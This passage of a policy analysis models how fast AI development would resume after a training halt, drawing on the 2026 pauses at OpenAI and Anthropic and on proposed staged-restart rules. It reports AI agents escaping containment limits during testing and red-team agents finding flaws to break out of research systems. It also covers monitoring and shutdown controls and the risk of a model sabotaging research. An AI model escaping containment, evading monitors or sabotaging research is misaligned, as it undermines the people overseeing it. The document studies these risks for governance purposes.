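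Suppose the follower in Gan's example advances from the first day, and the leader does not detect this for 36 months. The follower reaches the frozen frontier in month 12 and continues on its own research, at 13 percent of the speed the leader would have at the same level and date. By month 36 it is past the frontier by about as much as a full-speed leader would have advanced in the first ten months of the takeoff. If it then disclosed its system, the known frontier would rise by that amount in a day.

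The leader's compute has grown 64-fold, so its research restarts at eight times the original speed. It would cover the same ten months of progress in about 1.6 months, overtake the follower in just under two and reach the last milestone in month 39.6. The follower alone would have reached that milestone in about month 48. Gan reports the 39.6 figure, and the others are calculated from Gan's equations. The disclosure causes a very large jump in the known frontier, but the levels it covers arrive less than two months earlier than they otherwise would, and the last milestone arrives no earlier.

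The danger in this case comes during the two years when the follower is secretly ahead and the few months after that. In Gan's game, being overtaken at the frozen frontier is a strategic loss because a government might use a temporary lead before anyone reaches the top level. If only reaching the top level first matters, a breakout by this follower would not be decisive, and the month 18.9 date no longer applies.

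A follower with as much compute as the leader could advance at the leader's full speed after passing the frozen frontier. A leader that restarted with the same number of chips would then stay behind unless it learned from the follower's system or improved its own methods faster.

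## The training pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026

OpenAI paused and resumed some of its frontier training twice between July and October 2026. Anthropic paused part of its frontier training in the summer, later resumed it, and postponed its next large run in November. These are the closest real cases to a halt on frontier training, although each involved one company stopping for days or weeks while the others continued. The summer and September pauses followed incidents in which AI agents got past the limits meant to contain them during testing or training.

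### What OpenAI stopped in August

OpenAI announced its first pause on 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It had paused reinforcement learning (which includes the reasoning training behind o1 and R1) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI described the pause in the past tense, so it had probably ended by then.

A second part of the stop lasted longer. OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it checked its safeguards on smaller runs. The large run was for future versions of GPT-6 Astra, which was then unreleased. OpenAI restarted it on 28 August, according to the company's *Path to Astra* (2026).

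OpenAI continued smaller training runs and evaluations during its pause, and its two posts mention no limit on pretraining or on buying chips. Fortune (2026) reports that the number of experiments per researcher at OpenAI reached its highest recorded level in mid-August. By then, the median researcher was spending more than $600 a day on computing for AI agents, and the top tenth more than $7,000. The count does not measure how large or useful the experiments were, and agents may simply have made them easier to launch. Still, it fits the expectation that methods keep improving while the largest runs are paused.

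Right after the July incident, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever the models could execute code or use internet-connected tools. It soon restored restricted code execution, then reviewed the remaining work case by case and moved safety research to the new systems first. On 18 August, a significant number of jobs involving Astra or cybersecurity were still waiting. On 1 September, after the largest run had restarted, OpenAI was still holding back some smaller experimental runs.

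A compute ceiling would have produced the opposite order. OpenAI's rules depended on how capable a model was and what it could reach, so they could stop a small experiment and let a huge run proceed.

The conditions for restarting were mostly about security. OpenAI required stronger isolation for model-written programs and cut more of its higher-risk work off from the internet. It also extended automatic monitoring to all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which its stronger models used tools. If the monitor finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI also asked for stronger evidence that models behaved as intended throughout training, but it did not publish how much would be enough.

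### Eleven days in September

The second stop began after an incident on 20 September. OpenAI halted training, evaluation and internal use of its most capable models. It resumed reinforcement learning and internal use on 1 October, "11 days" after the pause began, according to a company statement quoted by the Indian news agency ANI. Some copies of the wire story, including NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents*, date the incident to 2 September, which looks like a misprint because it would make the stop 29 days long.

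The September stop was shorter than the one in August but affected research more. OpenAI's researchers temporarily lost the use of their strongest models, whereas in August they were running agents at a record rate. A ceiling on training alone would not have had this effect. Weaker models presumably remained available, and customers seem to have kept their access, since the statement refers to internal use.

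While OpenAI's training was paused, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September. Earlier that month, Sam Altman had talked to staff about coordinating a voluntary pause with other companies (Siddiqui, 2026, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*), but OpenAI then paused alone. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published at the end of November, OpenAI wrote that the September pause had come "at a real competitive cost" and that it makes such decisions without knowing whether other companies follow comparable standards.

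Before restarting, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research systems. The agents found previously unknown software flaws and badly configured services. OpenAI fixed these, tightened its network restrictions and improved its monitoring and shutdown systems. From then on, it trained frontier models without access to the live internet. OpenAI concluded only that its testing had found no easy way for agents to get online without the monitors noticing. This did not rule out a difficult way, or one that the monitors would catch.

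Outsiders had little say in OpenAI's restart. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported it on 23 October, 22 days after it happened. A day earlier, METR and Redwood Research, another organisation that evaluates AI safety, had published vulnerabilities they found in OpenAI's systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. OpenAI told them it had patched all those affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. Those flaws were separate from the ones the agents found, and the public has only OpenAI's word that the fixes for either set worked.

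### Anthropic's two pauses

Anthropic's summer pause was narrower. In a post on 31 August, the company said it had paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. These environments are simulated settings in which a model practises tasks. Training in lower-risk environments could continue. Anthropic also halted external cybersecurity evaluations.

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. His essay announcing the delay also repeated his call for the industry to pace frontier development. He wrote that no incident had prompted the delay, in a passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). Anthropic wanted time to better protect its model weights and improve the new model's alignment.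 It will wait longer if it is not satisfied by January, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

Amodei called six weeks very substantial, because the leading American companies are usually within a few months of one another and their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds six to 12 months. By his figures, the delay would use up an eighth to a quarter of the lead over China if all of Anthropic's progress stopped. But only pretraining is delayed, and the company can keep improving its existing models. METR had recently estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely with the help of AI. At that rate, a week of delay loses about as much progress as two weeks would have a year earlier.

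Anthropic also reassigned staff, which could slow its research for longer than six weeks. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that the company had already shifted dozens of technical staff to safety and security work, mainly from its reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference teams, and was now moving more than 100 others. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post argued that this makes the decision more than a delay. Unless the new work happens to improve capabilities, the company will have fewer untried methods in January than it would otherwise have had.

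Money is unlikely to be the constraint. Anthropic had raised $81 billion in its stock market debut on 19 November, and its shares rose 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement. The rise is weak evidence of what investors thought of the delay, because the essay covered much else and the shares were less than two weeks old. Heninger expects longer bans to slow an industry partly by scaring off investors, but the rise does suggest that a short, voluntary pause need not do so.

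### Whether a jump followed

The Epoch Capabilities Index is the natural place to look for a jump. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year over the previous two years. At that rate, the score rises about 0.4 points in 11 days (14 × 11/365). The table applies the same rate to each stop, assuming that all progress ceased for its whole length.

| Stop | Length | Worth in index points |
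|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's reinforcement learning on models for release | two weeks | 0.5 |
| OpenAI's largest planned run | at least 10 days, from the announcement to the restart | 0.4 or more |
| OpenAI's September stop | 11 days | 0.4 |
| Anthropic's higher-risk environments | several weeks | 0.3 for each week |
| Anthropic's next pretraining run | at least six weeks | 1.6 or more |

If OpenAI lost 11 full days to the September stop, its score on Epoch AI's index would differ by no more than 0.4 from what it would be if the company had made them all up in October. Epoch's estimates can shift that much by revision alone, as two editions of its tables put OpenAI's o1 at 142.3 and 142.7, although the model had not changed. The index's frontier score also reflects only the leading company, so it can keep rising while another company stands still.

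GPT-6 Astra could be mistaken for a jump in capabilities after the pause. OpenAI began releasing it on 3 September, six days after restarting its largest run, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called the model a "generational leap". According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), Astra came out of OpenAI's largest training run to date, on more than 100,000 chips. But the run that restarted on 28 August was for later versions, so it cannot explain Astra's abilities. Astra scored 167 on the index, against 150 for GPT-5 thirteen months earlier, which is about two points more than the average gain of 14 points a year would give. Those two points equal about seven weeks of average progress, so ordinary variation between releases is several times larger than anything the September stop could have caused.

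It is still unclear from later models whether catch-up growth occurred. OpenAI shelved the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, shortly before its planned release in October. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, dated 18 November 2026, the company still gave it as an example of a model it holds back when it needs more time to meet its safety standards. Public scores would not show catch-up growth inside OpenAI while the models that benefited remained unreleased.

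The pause also left little time for extra compute to build up. If a company's chips double every six months, as in Gan's model, 11 days add about 4 percent to the stock. Under the square-root assumption, research would then restart about 2 percent faster. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses roughly 20 percent of the inference compute it covers, which includes the model's attempts during reinforcement learning with tools. The new safeguards may therefore have used more compute than OpenAI gained during the pause, and its research could have restarted more slowly than before.

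OpenAI also had other uses for idle chips. By 11 September, heavy use of Astra had led it to stop accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT plan. This gave it a reason to use chips freed from training to serve customers, but there is no evidence of whether it did so in the second half of the month.

The pauses therefore can't test the overhang claim, because the difference between capabilities returning to trend after a halt and staying behind it is too small to see. Finer measurements might help in future. In November OpenAI decided to publish its models' perplexity over time. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and OpenAI calls it its closest approximation of a model's IQ. Pretraining teaches models to predict text, so perplexity probably wouldn't reveal a stop in reinforcement learning, but it could reveal a delay like Anthropic's if Anthropic published it too.

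### How quickly a stopped run can restart

OpenAI resumed its largest planned run 10 days after saying it was on hold, and resumed frontier training as a whole 11 days after stopping it. Its chips, staff and code were all still in place. Developers also save copies of a model during training, so an interrupted run can continue from the last copy. In this respect OpenAI was more like the American underground nuclear test programme of 1961, which was ready within two weeks, than the Pacific programme, which had been disbanded.

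Security work took up the time, because OpenAI had to find and repair flaws and move each job to a stricter environment. The jobs came back unevenly over weeks. A government that feared a rival's secret project might not wait for this work. In Gan's game between two countries, an agreement lasts longer if the leader can restart faster. Eleven days, including repairs, suggests that a large developer could restart in well under a month after a short stop.

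By the end of a halt of several years, staff would have left or moved to other work, and some of the software would no longer suit the newest chips. A two-week pause at a company that stayed busy throughout is little evidence of how long it would take to rebuild a team.

### Who decides that it is safe to continue

OpenAI published its most detailed terms, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, on 28 September, during that month's stop. The paper proposes that a company should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, an organised argument, backed by evidence, that the risks of an activity are acceptable. Aviation and nuclear power already use safety cases. OpenAI called them "an aspirational north star" and acknowledged that they would be hard to make as rigorous for AI, because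 each new level of capability brings unexpected behaviour.

A Chinese-language account, 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, sets out how the process would work:

1. The team that wants to train writes the safety case. It covers how training discourages bad behaviour, how the company contains the model, and how it monitors what the model does.
2. Someone from another team writes a dissenting report that looks for holes in the argument and gives a separate assessment of the risk. The training team has to answer it.
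3. Senior leaders review the case, including a head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Any one of them can veto the run.
4. During training, the run pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time.
5. If a new problem undermines the case, such as a newly found security flaw, a plan prepared in advance stops every run it affects.

The individual veto is the strongest part of the proposal because one firm objection is enough to block a run. If a safety chief had only one vote among several, colleagues under pressure to ship could outvote them. The weaknesses are that everyone with a veto works for OpenAI and that the proposal doesn't set a level of risk at which they must use it. Auditors would have enough access to check the claims in the case, and internal oversight bodies could read it, but neither would decide whether the run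 goes ahead.

OpenAI restarted three days after publishing these guidelines, while it was still putting them into practice. In its statement about the restart, it credited the testing, the repairs and the better monitoring, but did not mention a safety case. By 18 November it said it had introduced safety cases and that a model must pass a safety review before moving from one stage of development to the next. It also said these requirements slow its releases. The ban on live internet access is the easiest of its conditions for an outside inspector to check, because it concerns how a data centre is connected and requires no judgment about a model's intentions.

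Rules like these could also slow the use of advances that accumulate during a pause. Anthropic now assesses whether major new algorithms are safe, and whether people can still monitor the resulting models, before using the algorithms in training. After a long halt, many such algorithms would be waiting for review, and a company that assessed them one at a time could not use them all in its first training run.

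## Restarting in stages

Governments could also slow the use of accumulated chips and methods by letting training return gradually. A staged restart raises the amount of training allowed in steps, and a gated restart also requires a test, a safety case or an approval for each step. Either kind can preserve all of the delay from the halt or lose most of it, depending on how much research the rules allow once developers have more chips than before the halt.

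### Following the old path a year late

Gan shows how a developer could keep the whole delay. Before the halt, the developer spends half its compute on capability research. Its compute stock doubles every six months, so after a year's wait it is four times as large, and one eighth of it equals half of the old stock. If the developer limits research to one eighth, it restarts with the research compute and the models it had when it stopped. From then on, one eighth of its stock equals half of what it owned a year earlier, so research continues at the old pace and every milestone arrives exactly 12 months late.

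More generally, a developer that waits τ months has to cut the share of its compute used for research from one half to ½ × 2^(−τ/6). The share falls to one quarter for a six-month wait, about 3 percent for two years and less than 1 percent for three. A developer that waits a year and then goes straight back to using half its compute for research keeps only 5.2 months of the delay at the last milestone.

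The one-eighth rule does not depend on the disputed square-root relationship between compute and research speed. The developer has the same research compute and models as before, so it moves at the same speed however strongly speed depends on compute. A regulator would only need to know how much the stock of chips had grown.

Better algorithms are harder to allow for. If algorithms improved threefold during the year and the gain worked like extra compute, the developer would have to cut its research share to about one twenty-fourth to stay on the old path (arithmetic). Regulators can count chips, but published estimates of algorithmic progress range from 1.5-fold to 60-fold a year. The rule preserves the delay, but it also lets progress resume at its old speed. In Gan's scenario, the developer still crosses the upper half of the capability range in about three months.

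The rule leaves seven eighths of the compute for customers and safety research. In the safest policy Gan studies, safety research gets all the compute for the first year and the full seven eighths after that. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 2 percent, but customers get nothing for 30 months. If safety research drops to its usual 5 percent of compute after the first year, the probability is 9 percent and customers lose about half the value of two years' services.

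Both results assume that a month of safety research at the usual effort removes 8.3 percent of all later danger. Nobody has measured this figure. Gan chose it to reproduce the AI Futures Project's judgment that good regulation could cut a 75 percent risk to about 40 percent.

### Raising a compute threshold

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues has a procedure for changing its limits, which governments could use for a staged restart. A technical body proposes each change, and either the United States or China can veto it. The body's head can change a threshold immediately if waiting would create a security risk, but the change lapses after 30 days unless both countries approve it.

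The draft also requires developers to submit their code, data and a compute estimate before each run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve the run in writing, and it may use only methods on an approved list. The technical body can order a pause if the model shows worrying abilities, and it tests finished models to decide whether the thresholds need revision.

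A compute threshold limits the size of training runs but leaves the capabilities of the resulting models uncertain. Scher and colleagues would rather limit capabilities directly, but they say nobody can confidently predict what a new system will be able to do before it is trained. If the ceiling rose from 10²⁴ to 10²⁵ FLOP after a two-year halt in which algorithms became three times as efficient each year, a run at the new ceiling would be equivalent to a 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP run at the start of the halt. Barnett estimates that frontier models in 2025 took between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP to train, so this single increase could bring developers back to where the frontier stood when the halt began.

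The draft separately limits further training of models built before the agreement to 10²³ FLOP. A tenfold increase would let developers give their strongest old models about as much reasoning training as DeepSeek gave R1, roughly 7 × 10²³ FLOP. Raising this limit first might therefore produce faster gains than raising the limit on new models.

A ceiling on single runs also leaves developers free to use their accumulated chips for many smaller experiments. To repeat the old path, the rules would have to limit all research compute. If that limit started at the pre-halt level and doubled every six months, the delay would depend on when each doubling came. In Gan's scenario, after a one-year halt, the last milestone would be 13.8 months late if each doubling came at the end of a six-month period and 9.9 months late if it came at the beginning (calculated from the model's equations).

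### Minimum shares, older models and a cap on risk

The AI Futures Project regards a complete pause as a stopgap until governments have rules that let training resume, and it proposes three such rules. The first would make companies use at least 70 percent of their compute for outside customers and 25 percent for safety research, leaving at most 5 percent for improving capabilities.

Regulators would struggle to tell safety research from capability research, so companies would have to publish the code and results of their safety work, with limited exceptions. A company that used its safety compute to improve its models would then be paying for work that also helped its competitors. But if the rules required too much publication, companies might make safety experiments less useful by keeping their best models and methods out of them. The project would therefore start with a safety minimum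 of about 5 percent and raise it once the arrangement worked. Companies would also have to stop buying AI-generated data and training on customers' conversations, so that the compute spent on customers could not produce training material for the next model.

These minimums fix how a company divides its computing power, but its total can still grow. A company held to 5 percent could buy more chips to restore its research speed. The AI Futures Project wants governments to measure capabilities and adjust the shares if progress is too fast.

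The second rule would let companies do AI research only with AI models that finished training at least nine months earlier. This would slow progress most when models were improving fastest, because the gap between the newest model and the permitted one would then be widest. The rule would also delay when a capable model could sabotage research or train its successor to share its goals. Auditors would have to judge whether each use of a model counted as AI research.

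After a year-long halt, every existing model would be more than nine months old, so this rule would forbid nothing until new models appeared. The table compares ways of restarting after a 12-month halt at the beginning of Gan's takeoff. The last two rows come from the model's equations. The calculation of the minimum shares assumes, as the AI Futures Project does, that safety research advances capabilities as much as another 5 percent of compute would.

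| Rule after the restart | Delay of the last milestone | Time to cross the upper half of the capability range |
|---|---|---|
| No limit, with half of compute on research | 5.2 months | 2.1 months |
| One eighth of compute on research | 12.0 months | 2.9 months |
| Minimum shares of 70 and 25 percent | 13.3 months | 3.0 months |
| Half of compute on research, using models at least nine months old | 12.1 months | 5.1 months |

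All three limits keep the one-year delay, though under the rule on older models it shrinks to about nine months at lower capability levels before growing back to 12. That rule also gives people the most time with the strongest systems, which is when the AI Futures Project thinks time matters most.

The same settings would not be enough after a longer halt. After two years, the minimum shares would keep about 18 of the 24 months and the nine-month rule almost 19, compared with 12.5 for an unrestricted restart. Compute would have grown 16-fold, so even a small share would support more research than before the halt. Governments would have to set the limits according to how many chips had accumulated. Staying on the old path would then mean holding research to about 3 percent of compute, and small errors by auditors could matter a great deal.

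The third rule would limit risk directly. Independent assessors with an employee's access to each company would estimate its risk for the coming period, and the company would have to keep the risk of a catastrophe such as human extinction below, for example, 1 percent a month. Companies could then move quickly when they had good evidence of safety, and they would have a reason to choose safer methods even when these use more compute. The AI Futures Project calls this its best guess at the ideal system but also the hardest to run well. Companies would put pressure on assessors, and a government could use biased assessments to punish a company it disliked without anyone being able to prove the bias. OpenAI's own terms for continuing a training run do not set a level of risk.

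Under a monthly cap on risk, the total risk still depends on how long the takeoff lasts. If three companies each run a 1 percent risk of catastrophe a month, the combined probability compounds to about 42 percent over an 18-month takeoff and could reach about 60 percent over 30 months.

### When a slower restart adds risk

Minimum shares and the rule on older models fix the pace of development but leave the risk uncertain. Under a risk cap, the pace is uncertain because development has to wait until researchers know enough to meet the cap. Gan compares the three rules in a takeoff without an earlier halt, setting each to use up a 12-month lead. These settings differ from the AI Futures Project's examples. The minimum shares leave 7.7 percent of compute for capability research, the models used for research are 21 months old, and the risk cap is about 1.6 percent a month for each company. The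 probability of catastrophe at full speed is 75 percent, and the table shows the change from that figure in percentage points.

| Rule | Safety research as productive as assumed | A quarter as productive | Safety research achieves nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum shares | −58.6 | −15.3 | +5.4 |
| Older models for research | −6.8 | +12.1 | +16.8 |
| Cap on monthly risk | −10.5 | +24.5 | – |

If safety research achieves nothing, the extra months spent with dangerous systems bring no protection. The rule on older models does worst in the last column because it adds most of its time near the end, when systems are most dangerous. Minimum shares do well in the first two columns because they move a lot of compute into safety research early, and that research protects every later system.

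The ranking changes if safety research becomes more productive as compute grows. In that version of the model, the cap lowers the probability by 73.7 points, the minimum shares by 70.9 and the older-model rule by 36. The AI Futures Project expects something like this because it thinks stronger AI systems will help with alignment. The model also leaves out the risk that a misaligned system could sabotage research, so it probably understates the value of the older-model rule.

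A year-long halt followed by the one-eighth rule is a less extreme case, because development returns to its old pace. In Gan's results, the final probability of catastrophe is about 5 percentage points lower than after an unrestricted restart if safety research works as assumed, and about 5 points higher if it achieves nothing. Most of the halt's benefit comes from the safety work done during it, and the case for a staged restart is strongest if that work continues to help afterwards.

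### When governments might lift the limits

Scher and colleagues suggest conditions for ending their halt altogether:

- Researchers on alignment have a record, over years, of solving problems in the field.
- Experts agree on how well the methods for aligning superintelligence work.
- Strong controls prevent misuse and the spread of dangerous systems.
- A single, globally monitored project carries out further development with due caution.

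World leaders might add conditions on unemployment, the concentration of power or international stability. The list is tentative, and the draft sets no measurable standard for any item.

The last condition would do most to prevent a jump, because a single project doing all frontier development could decide how fast to use the accumulated chips without worrying that a competitor would use them first. The conditions on alignment are harder to judge during a halt, because researchers would be building their track record on systems much weaker than superintelligence. The draft lets the technical body approve runs above the ceiling for safety evaluations, which could help, but each such run would also produce some of the capability the halt is meant to prevent.

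The halt might also end with none of these conditions met. Scher and colleagues accept that leaders might one day have to weigh the danger of a secret project against the danger of abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence themselves. They want a halt that can last decades, and say one of around five years might reduce risk substantially but might not be enough.

Dario Amodei of Anthropic has argued for a much shorter delay. According to Gan, Amodei's September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* says that slowing capability gains could allow a year or two for alignment, testing and interpretability (the study of how models work inside). Amodei also thinks that safety research yields much more with current models than it did a few years earlier.

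A rough calculation shows how much this argument depends on productivity. In Gan's scenario, one year of safety research at the usual effort, followed by the old path at the old pace, lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 40 percent. By the same formula, a second year would lower it to about 18 percent. If safety research were half as productive, two years would lower it only to about 41 percent. The 40 percent is an assumption, so these figures can't show that Amodei is right, but they suggest that a second year could be worthwhile even if research were much less productive than expected.

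### The lead as a limit

A staged restart binds only the developers who comply with it. The AI Futures Project expects that China would catch up in about a year if American developers stopped, while Scher and colleagues estimate about six months for the nearest Chinese company. If the United States halted alone for a year, China could catch up around the time of the restart, and American developers would have no lead left as they slowly resumed training.

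A three-month halt would leave some of the American lead over China, but a slow restart could still use up the rest. Amodei's year or two is longer than the lead he gives, which is rarely more than six to 12 months. Slowing down uses up less of the lead than stopping does, but a slowdown that delayed American systems by two years would still give China time to pass them unless China slowed down too.

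Gan calculates how much a limited lead restricts a gated restart. Suppose a regulator promises to keep monthly risk below a cap and to delay no milestone by more than 12 months. Without safety research, just operating the strongest system would carry about 57 times the risk the cap allows, so researchers would have to halve the risk almost six times. With all compute on safety research, each halving takes 2.9 months at the assumed productivity, and the total is 17.2 months. The developer has 30 months, the 18-month takeoff plus the 12-month lead.

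If safety research is less than 57 percent as productive as assumed, no schedule can meet both the cap and the deadline. A year of safety research followed by the one-eighth rule, with all spare compute going to safety, meets both if productivity is at least 69 percent of the assumed level. With a six-month lead, these thresholds rise to about 72 and 91 percent (calculated from the same formulas). If the regulator kept the cap and gave up the deadline, the delay would be 25 months at half the assumed productivity and 52 months at a quarter. In either case, the gate would last longer than any lead that anyone currently claims.

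The number of chips the rival has matters as much as the length of the lead. If both sides have equal methods and their chips grow at the same rate, a rival keeps pace with a leader under the one-eighth rule by using as much compute for research as the leader does. A country with a quarter of the leader's chips could do that by using half of them for research. With a tenth of the leader's chips, roughly China's share of older compute in Davidson's account of Plan A, using half would give it less than half the leader's research compute, and it would fall behind again.

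After a two-year halt, the leader's research share would be about 3 percent of its compute. A rival with a tenth of its chips could put more compute into research than the leader, and would also have had an extra year to advance alone. A country with a large advantage in chips may therefore be able to tolerate a slow return from a short halt. This would be much harder after a long halt, because the rule that preserves the delay also removes most of that advantage.

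### Replies to the objection

Pacing would also slow Chinese companies, because American companies would have weaker models for them to distil and fewer new methods for them to steal. The AI Futures Project's estimate already includes this effect. China's lag is four to eight months, but the project expects catching up to take about a year because there would be less to copy. Counting the effect again would overstate the lead.

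Better security could add time that the estimate leaves out. The AI Futures Project says American companies cannot yet protect their systems against a determined government, so China might get a superhuman system soon after an American company built one. If companies improved their security quickly enough while they developed more slowly, they might end up with a larger lead. The requirement to publish safety research would tend to shrink the lead, since Chinese developers could read it too. The project accepts this because publication helps enforce the rules, but it is more reluctant to have the United States alone publish all its AI research.

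The AI Futures Project also says the United States could speed up again if China were about to take the lead. After a year's halt, lifting the one-eighth limit would double research speed in Gan's model. This would protect the lead but give up the delay at later levels, and the race would resume with more chips than before. Officials would have to notice the threat in time without declaring one too soon. The project would adjust the risk cap to China's pace, loosening it if China accelerated. A cap set this way would be based on competition and may allow far more risk than people would otherwise accept.

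The objection is weaker when the gates apply to everyone. The AI Futures Project thinks domestic pacing can gain about a year at most, while an international agreement could gain years or even decades. China might also adopt similar rules without a formal agreement, because it too wants to avoid a catastrophe. Both countries' experience with domestic rules would then help them set up an agreement.

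The choice of rule would affect which countries agreed. A common ceiling on training would let the country behind catch up and then hold both countries there, so the leader would have to give up its advantage. Equal percentage limits on research would preserve the leader's advantage in chips, so they would appeal more to Washington than to Beijing. Under either rule, both governments would have to trust the inspectors. The AI Futures Project expects that agreeing on auditors would be harder for the two governments than for the United States alone, and checking a government's compute requires stronger technology than checking a company's.

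An agreement between the two countries would not cover everyone either. Scher and colleagues estimate that the next closest developer elsewhere would catch up in a couple of years. That allows a slower staged restart than six months does, but it still limits how slow the restart could be unless other countries joined or lost access to chips. A longer agreement also lets more chips accumulate, so the permitted research share would have to keep falling, and any country that left would gain more by ignoring the limit.

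Governments could test some of these rules before they need them. The AI Futures Project recommends trying out a safety minimum of 5 to 20 percent of compute now and negotiating auditors' access in advance. Such a trial would show whether auditors can classify research reliably and how much companies' published safety work helps their competitors. If governments waited until a halt to settle those questions, the lead would shrink in the meantime.
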